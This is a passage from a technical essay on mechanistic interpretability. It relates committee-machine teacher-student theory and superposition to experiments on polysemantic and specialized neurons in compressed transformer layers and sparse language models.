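But Elhage and colleagues consider this variant a weak model because trained networks bypass the hidden ReLU. If features lie between 0 and 1, a large enough positive offset keeps every neuron switched on. The layer is then linear, and the output offsets can subtract the added constant. We could again rotate the neurons without changing any output, even though each one has an activation function. Removing the hidden offsets did not solve the problem, because a network with enough features simulated an offset by averaging over many of them. An activation function makes neuron-level structure possible, but the task must also require the nonlinearity, so the absolute-value task and the networks that compute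 100 functions are better places to look for this structure.

### Mixed neurons with room for every feature

Even when neurons are a privileged basis, features can lie off their axes although there are few enough to fit. For sparse features, the pressure to line up with the neurons can be very small. Consider two features and two neurons, rotated by 45 degrees:

h₁ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2)

h₂ = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/√2)

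Both neurons take input from both features, but the readouts √2(h₁ − h₂) for x₁ and √2·h₂ for x₂ are exact whenever only one feature is active. If both are active, one readout is too high and the other too low by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is active with probability p, and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected loss is p²/3, compared with zero if each feature had its own neuron.

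At p = 0.01, the loss from misaligned neurons is about 0.00003, a hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature. At p = 1, it is 0.33, four times the loss from dropping a feature. Training is therefore under strong pressure to separate these neurons when features are dense. When features are sparse, a mild penalty on the weights or noise in the gradients could outweigh the remaining error, and the neurons might stay mixed.

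Some computations call for mixed neurons even when the features are dense. The product of two inputs is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so two squaring neurons with output weights of ¼ and −¼ can multiply any two numbers. If x₁ and x₂ are the features, both neurons are polysemantic. If the features are the sum and the difference, both are monosemantic. Neither description involves superposition, because there are only two dimensions to represent.

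Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove superposition. In a layer without superposition, a linear change of coordinates can give each feature its own axis, but those axes may not line up with the neurons. In superposition, no such change of coordinates exists because there are more features than axes.

### Teachers as wide as their inputs

Most of the theory of committee machines assumes far more inputs than hidden units. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) instead let the number of inputs N and the number of hidden units K grow together, with the number of examples proportional to the number of weights. The teacher's weights are random, so its weight vectors are not exactly perpendicular. The student is given the distribution of these weights and uses the data optimally.

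Overlaps that would be negligible in a narrow network add up in a wide one. Two random vectors of length one in 200 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.07. If the teacher has 100 units, the squares of a random student unit's overlaps with all of them add up to about 0.5, compared with 1 for an exact match with one of them. The fourth powers add up to less than 0.01.

For Gaussian inputs, an activation function is a sum of uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. How well the student reproduces the quadratic part depends on squared overlaps, so the student can learn this part by adjusting thousands of small overlaps together. It cannot learn the cubic and higher parts this way and has to match individual teacher units.

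The theory therefore has two phases. With less data, the student makes the same predictions as the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, without separating the teacher's features. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or take only the values 1 and −1. With more data, student units begin to align with teacher units. Even in the universal phase, the student predicts better than a network with fixed random hidden weights, so it has learned something about the teacher's features as a group.

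With ReLU units, the student can come very close to the teacher before any unit specializes. The linear part accounts for 73% of the variance of a ReLU unit's activation, the quadratic part for 23%, and all higher parts together for about 3%. An unspecialized wide student with enough data to learn the linear and quadratic parts can account for about 97% of the variance in the teacher's output. In the narrow theory, an unspecialized ReLU student learns only the linear part. S-shaped units have no quadratic part, so the error of a wide student with such units stays constant until the units specialize, then drops.

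The units of such a student are also better models of polysemantic neurons than the unspecialized units of a narrow student. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, its weight matrix is a rotation of the teacher's that preserves the sum of the weight vectors. If the teacher has 100 units, a typical student unit overlaps with each of them by roughly 0.1, positively or negatively. Each student unit is a different mixture of the teacher's features, whereas the weights of a narrow student's unit lie almost entirely in directions unrelated to the teacher. As long as there are no more teacher units than inputs, the student's weight vectors still span every feature's direction. This is polysemanticity without superposition, in a network with one neuron per feature and dense inputs.

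The comparison also shows that a basis can be privileged to different degrees. A ReLU layer lacks the full rotation symmetry of squaring units. But if we randomly rotate a wide ReLU layer while preserving the sum of its weight vectors, only the higher parts of its output change, and the mean squared change is about 7% of the output's variance. Training can favor the teacher's own vectors over such a rotation only through this small part of the output.

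### Strong features first

The thresholds at which units specialize depend on the teacher's output weights. In one example from Barbier and colleagues, half of the teacher's output weights are ±1.34 and half are ±0.45. Student units first align with the teacher units with larger output weights, then with the rest at a second threshold. For a tanh-shaped activation function and half as many units as inputs, the second threshold is about ten examples per weight. Crossing it has little effect on the error, since the stronger half of the units accounts for 90% of the variance.

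Between the two thresholds, some student units match a teacher unit and the rest remain mixed. Simpler theories rule out this kind of partly specialized state. Specialization spreads gradually from the strongest units to weaker ones when the output weights vary continuously, but nearly all units specialize together when the weights are equal.

In the equations for a network with two hidden layers, units in the second layer can specialize only if some in the first already have. However, a student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix by itself. This improves its predictions, but looking at the neurons of one layer would reveal little of what it has learned.

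Barbier and colleagues do not expect all their formulas to be exact. For squaring units with Gaussian weights, their equations sometimes predict specialization even though it is impossible. The specialized and unspecialized solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that the theory maximizes, so numerical error could explain the wrong prediction. For activation functions without a quadratic part, they conjecture that the theory for one hidden layer is exact.

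The predictions also hold for some inputs that are not independent Gaussian numbers, such as images with correlated pixels. In one test, a random teacher labeled images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. The measured error agreed with the theory except when there were few examples. Barbier and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a few directions in which the images vary much more than in others. However, because the teacher was random, it had no features such as loops or strokes for the student to find.

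### Finding the specialized solution

The theory predicts what an ideal student would learn, but practical algorithms may not learn it. Barbier and colleagues tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights according to how well they explain the data, and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. When the samplers started near the teacher's weights, they followed the specialized solution. When started from random weights, both algorithms quickly reached an unspecialized plateau and then improved very slowly. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, the time needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

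The evidence comes from simulations with at most a few hundred inputs, and it does not prove that every fast algorithm must fail. Some runs at these sizes reach the specialized solution. With 150 inputs, tanh-shaped units and equal output weights, Barbier and colleagues found that the sampler did so even from random weights. When the output weights followed a Gaussian distribution, the experiments were inconclusive about whether specialization is hard to reach. When the hidden weights were restricted to 1 and −1, however, a simpler sampling method specialized only if it started near the teacher.

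Giving the student more neurons reduced its error through averaging, but the student still did not separate the teacher's 100 features. A ReLU student trained with Adam typically stalls at twice the error that the theory predicts for the universal phase, because the theory averages the predictions of many possible students. Averaging s students gives (s + 1)/s times the predicted error. When the student had 500 units and the teacher 100, the student's error was close to 1.2 times the prediction, which is what an average of five unspecialized students would give.

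These experiments reuse a fixed dataset. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* considers online learning instead, with all output weights equal to one. Up to a constant factor, it estimates that specialization takes

K^r / (log K)^(r − 2)

examples, where r is the lowest degree above two that is present in the activation function. For tanh, r is 3. For ReLU, which has no cubic part, it is 4. Doubling the width from 100 to 200 units, and the number of inputs with it, would multiply the required number of examples by about 7 for tanh and 12 for ReLU, while the number of weights only quadruples.

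The power comes from the slow growth of small overlaps. Among many teacher units, the best match for a student unit starts with an overlap of about √(log K/K). This overlap then grows at a rate proportional to its square for tanh and its cube for ReLU. Very large networks also need a smaller learning rate, or noise would overwhelm this growth. In simulations with a fixed learning rate and up to 560 units, specialization took fewer steps, and the number of steps scaled as K^(1 + r/2)/(log K)^(r/2 − 1), as the theory predicts for training without noise. According to the paper, this is because a student that has learned the linear and quadratic parts keeps correcting any disturbance to them, which removes much of the noise.

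Exponential time and a fixed power of K are compatible. With a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, the specialized solution exists but seems hard to find, whereas with a continuing supply of new examples, ordinary gradient descent eventually finds individual teacher units. The estimate may be too pessimistic for training that reuses examples, because other work cited in the paper shows that reuse can help a network find directions that are hard to learn in a single pass.

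In narrow networks, ReLU students specialize gradually because even slight specialization improves the quadratic part of their output. A wide student can learn that part without specializing, so ReLU loses this advantage over S-shaped units. In the online theory, ReLU students even need more examples than tanh students. The gradual transition in narrow committee machines is therefore weak evidence that modern networks with ReLU or GELU neurons specialize easily.

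Units can still specialize when there are many features and the features overlap. In several of the paper's simulations, the teacher has 200 units and 50 inputs, so its vectors cannot all be perpendicular, yet student units come to match individual teacher units. But these students have as many units as the teacher and receive dense inputs, so the simulations do not show what a narrow layer would do with sparse features.

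### What this gives interpretability

Researchers can use these results to work out what a mixed neuron in a trained model might mean. If the layer's coordinates are not privileged, the mixing has no significance. In a wide layer that has not specialized, it means that training has found a useful combination of features without separating them. More data or longer training could then make the neurons easier to interpret, whereas a layer in superposition would still have too few neurons for its features.

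The student that accounts for 97% of the teacher's variance shows that good predictions are not enough to tell these cases apart. The remaining 3% could have little effect on the network's benchmark performance but matter a great deal to someone who wants to explain the network neuron by neuron.

Nobody knows the teacher of a language model, so researchers cannot measure teacher-student overlaps. For an ideal student, however, Barbier and colleagues use the fact that a second, independently sampled student can replace the teacher in every overlap. Researchers could therefore train two networks and look for matching neurons. Two specialized students would match neuron by neuron, while two unspecialized students would make similar predictions but have few matching neurons, and a rotation would relate their layers. Training the networks on different examples would be safer, because in Barbier,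 Gerace and colleagues' memorization solution, students of the same dataset can agree with one another without matching the teacher.

Vision models provide some evidence of this kind. Elhage and colleagues cite neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, and many cases of similar neurons in different networks. Such matches would be unlikely if training had settled on an arbitrary rotation of the features. But they involve neurons that researchers had already recognized as interpretable, so they provide little evidence about the other neurons in the same layers.

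## Tests in language models

Nobody knows the true features of natural language, so *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a small language model whose neurons are easy to interpret and uses one of the model's layers as the teacher.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The model is a five-layer transformer that learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. In each layer, the MLP block, which is the part of a transformer that contains its neurons, computes

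output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Here x is a vector of 256 numbers, V_in holds the input weights of 8,192 neurons, and V_out holds their output weights. For each token, TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the average neuron is active on about 0.1% of tokens.

To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 neurons at random. For each one, GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and described what they had in common. Using only this description, it judged whether each of 20 new passages activated the neuron; ten did and ten did not. The score is the average share of correct answers, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

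| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense model with 8,192 neurons scores 0.20 lower than the sparse one, which suggests that width alone does not make neurons interpretable. Making the dense model eight times wider raised its score by only 0.06, and the confidence intervals for the two widths overlap. This agrees with the results for small models that have more neurons than they need.

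The table doesn't include a narrow sparse model. Korznikov and colleagues trained several but scored only the wide sparse model, so sparsity might help only when there are enough neurons. Bricken and colleagues had found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron could be active at a time. Sparser models also need more width to reach the same loss. Across the 35 models in the study, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raised the loss about as much as a 2.3-fold increase in width lowered it.

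Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active but left the text unchanged, whereas Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer.

Some of the gain may come from the scoring method. A dense neuron is weakly active on many tokens, and a description of its strongest examples predicts these weak activations poorly. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a similar test on ordinary language models. Keeping only the ten largest activations in a layer, without retraining, raised the score from 0.71 to 0.77 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.75 to 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B. The tests are not identical, so we cannot subtract this increase from the 0.20.

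The 0.5 expected from guessing is also a weak baseline. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the same two models scored 0.68 and 0.66 with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. An autoencoder with some components frozen at random values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. A high score therefore shows that a unit's activity is easy to describe, but not that training gave the unit its role.

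Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognizable concept for each. One responds to the lesson at the end of a story, and another to loud noises. Weak activations are less specific. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something strange:", but at a tenth of its peak strength it also responds to "that" and "it" in ordinary sentences.

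### Compressing the layer

For the compression test, Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse model's middle layer as the teacher. The student had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the teacher, and any number of them could be active at once. They trained it only to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and it reached a normalized squared error of 0.078.

They then measured which neurons are active together. For each teacher neuron, they averaged each student neuron's activation over the inputs on which the teacher neuron was active, and scaled the averages to add up to one. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of a typical teacher neuron's total, compared with 819 if the total were spread evenly. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a typical student neuron's total.

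The second number adds little to the first. If 8,192 teacher neurons each involve 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 pairs, or an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The more informative result is that each teacher neuron involves only a small share of the student neurons.

Neither number measures how many features a student neuron computes, because eight teacher neurons are active at once. A student neuron that exactly copied one teacher neuron would still look polysemantic by this measure. Seven other teacher neurons would be active whenever the copied one was, and if all eight were about equally strong, the copied one would supply only an eighth of the student neuron's total. The rest could be spread over hundreds of teacher neurons, depending on the context.

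Another result from Korznikov and colleagues has the same problem. They found that teacher neurons that are often active together have more similar footprints than neurons that rarely are, and they interpret this as the student merging features that occur together. But such neurons are active on many of the same inputs, so their footprints would be similar even if the student kept their features separate.

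Student neuron 310 is better evidence of real mixing. The four teacher neurons that contribute most to it respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Each position in the text holds only one token, so these four are unlikely to be active at the same time, and the student neuron must respond to them separately. The teacher neurons also have unrelated effects. For example, the "own" neuron promotes names of body parts, and the "they" neuron promotes verbs.

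Korznikov and colleagues also compared each student neuron's weight vector with an average of the teacher neurons' vectors, weighted by each teacher neuron's share of the student neuron's total. The cosine similarity was about 0.60 for both input and output weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. The student's weights are clearly related to the teacher's, but a cosine of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the student's vector.

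### Why the student might not copy

If the student followed the pattern that Şimşek and colleagues found in narrow students, 1,023 of its 1,024 neurons would copy teacher neurons, and the last would average the other 7,169 teacher neurons. Neuron 310 does not fit this pattern. We do not know how many other neurons do, because Korznikov and colleagues compared student vectors with weighted averages, not with the closest single teacher vector.

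If copying is indeed rare, there are many possible reasons, because the two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Narrow committee machine | Compressed language-model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Independent Gaussian numbers | Correlated activations from text |
| Teacher neurons active on an input | Nearly all | 8 of 8,192 |
| Output | One number | 256 numbers |
| Teacher input vectors | Perpendicular | 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions, so mostly not perpendicular |
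| Activation function | erf in both networks | ReLU, with TopK only in the teacher |
| Student size | 8 to 16 neurons, at many width ratios | 1,024 neurons, at a ratio of one eighth |

Both experiments used squared error, so the loss function cannot explain their different results, although it did determine whether neurons were shared in the networks that computed 100 functions. Sharing neurons causes less error when activity is sparse, and separate outputs remove most of the benefit of averaging.

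TopK also makes exact copying impossible. A student neuron with the same weights as a teacher neuron is active whenever its input sum is positive, even when the teacher neuron is not among the top eight. The copy then contributes to the output when the teacher neuron does not. A student network might therefore not learn copies even if it had enough neurons to copy every teacher neuron.

The test covers one layer of one small model, and all 35 language models use the same random seed. Children's stories also contain few abstract ideas, and Korznikov and colleagues note that the neurons mostly represent grammatical patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions.

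### Students of an ordinary layer

A similar experiment in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* avoids the problem with TopK. Its teacher is a layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons, and its students have the same architecture, so they can copy any teacher neuron exactly. The students trained on about 330 million tokens of web text to reproduce the layer's outputs. A teacher neuron counts as matched if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single student neuron.

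| Student neurons | Teacher neurons matched | Matches per 100 student neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7 |

The narrowest student has the same width ratio as the one Korznikov and colleagues trained. If all but one of its neurons were copies, it would have almost 100 matches per 100 student neurons, but it has about seven. Its output is still fairly accurate, with 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2% for the widest student.

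Imperfect training, rather than a shortage of neurons, may explain some of the missing matches. The widest student could have copied the whole layer, yet it failed to match more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons.

Committee-machine theory better predicts which neurons a student copies. In the theory, a narrow student learns the strongest teacher units first. Activation energy varies by four orders of magnitude across the neurons in the Gemma layer, and it was the paper's best predictor of whether a teacher neuron was matched. A randomly chosen matched neuron has higher energy than a randomly chosen unmatched one 73% of the time for the widest student and 94% of the time for the narrowest.

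A student may also reproduce a neuron's effect without having a counterpart to it, as with neuron 4300. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of teacher neurons had no match but still left a clear trace in the output. The student's activations explained a median of 62% of the variance in these neurons' activations, compared with 86% for matched neurons and 53% for neurons of similar energy that had neither a match nor a clear trace. The small gap between 62% and 53% makes it hard to distinguish neurons that the student represents jointly from those it barely represents.

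Korznikov and colleagues also trained a student with the same width and TopK rule as its teacher. The student was a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer, usually with many more units than the layer has. Its normalized error was only about 0.01, but the best match for a teacher neuron had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for the output weights and 0.56 for the input weights. As with wide committee machines, a student can predict its teacher almost perfectly before its units match the teacher's.

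### Neurons as units of analysis

Many interpretability researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying learned features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, describes up to 34 million features for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are worth studying again. They ask how many neurons a language model needs for a particular behavior, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the subject of a sentence.

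The method ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, keeps the top ones and fixes all others at their average activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the full model's preference almost perfectly. This total counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from learned features were similar in size.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP block's outputs instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because neurons form a privileged basis, while the outputs, which mix the neurons linearly, do not.

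They also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 by hand, in six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

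These results show that a few neurons can control a behavior, but the same neurons could also take part in many other behaviors. In the compression test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, a teacher neuron involves about 20 student neurons, even though each student neuron is associated with far more teacher neurons. Sparse circuits are therefore compatible with polysemantic neurons.

Direct tests of individual neurons are less encouraging. In a study by Ye and colleagues, one author judged 50 neurons, 50 sparse autoencoder features and 50 transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which were which. The author found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. On the automated test, neurons scored within about 0.02 of the learned features in both models when only the top ten activations were kept. Neurons thus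 do nearly as well as sparse autoencoder features, but most of both are hard to interpret by human judgment.

How interpretable a neuron seems depends on which of its activations one examines. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when tested only on their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the examples came from the whole range. The paper treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, because a gated neuron can respond to a different input direction for each sign.

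Neurons in ordinary dense models also miss narrow features. The paper tested 1,500 two-word phrases by finding the best unit for each and checking whether its strongest activation fell on that phrase. Transcoder features passed this test for 76% of the phrases, while neurons in dense models passed for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which sends each token to a few of its 128 groups of neurons, neurons passed for 20%. This model has many more neurons per layer and limits which ones can be active, so the result does not show how much of the higher pass rate comes from width and how much from sparsity.

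A transcoder may learn features that don't exist in the original model. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread warns that transcoders can represent a computation differently from the model they imitate. Features that match individual neurons seem more trustworthy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained two transcoders with 32,000 features on the same Gemma 3 4B layer from different random starts. The two had about 9,800 features in common, 78% of which matched neurons. With a million features, they had 22,000 in common, 48% of which matched neurons.

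Viewed as students, these transcoders specialize well. In the smallest, 78% of the layer's neurons had a matching feature, and this share rose to 93% with 256,000 features. But a match does not show whether the original neuron is monosemantic, because a student of a real layer can specialize perfectly while reproducing the layer's polysemantic neurons. For example, neuron 5039 in this layer responds to both "red" and "transparent", and the feature that matches it in one publicly available transcoder has the same two meanings.
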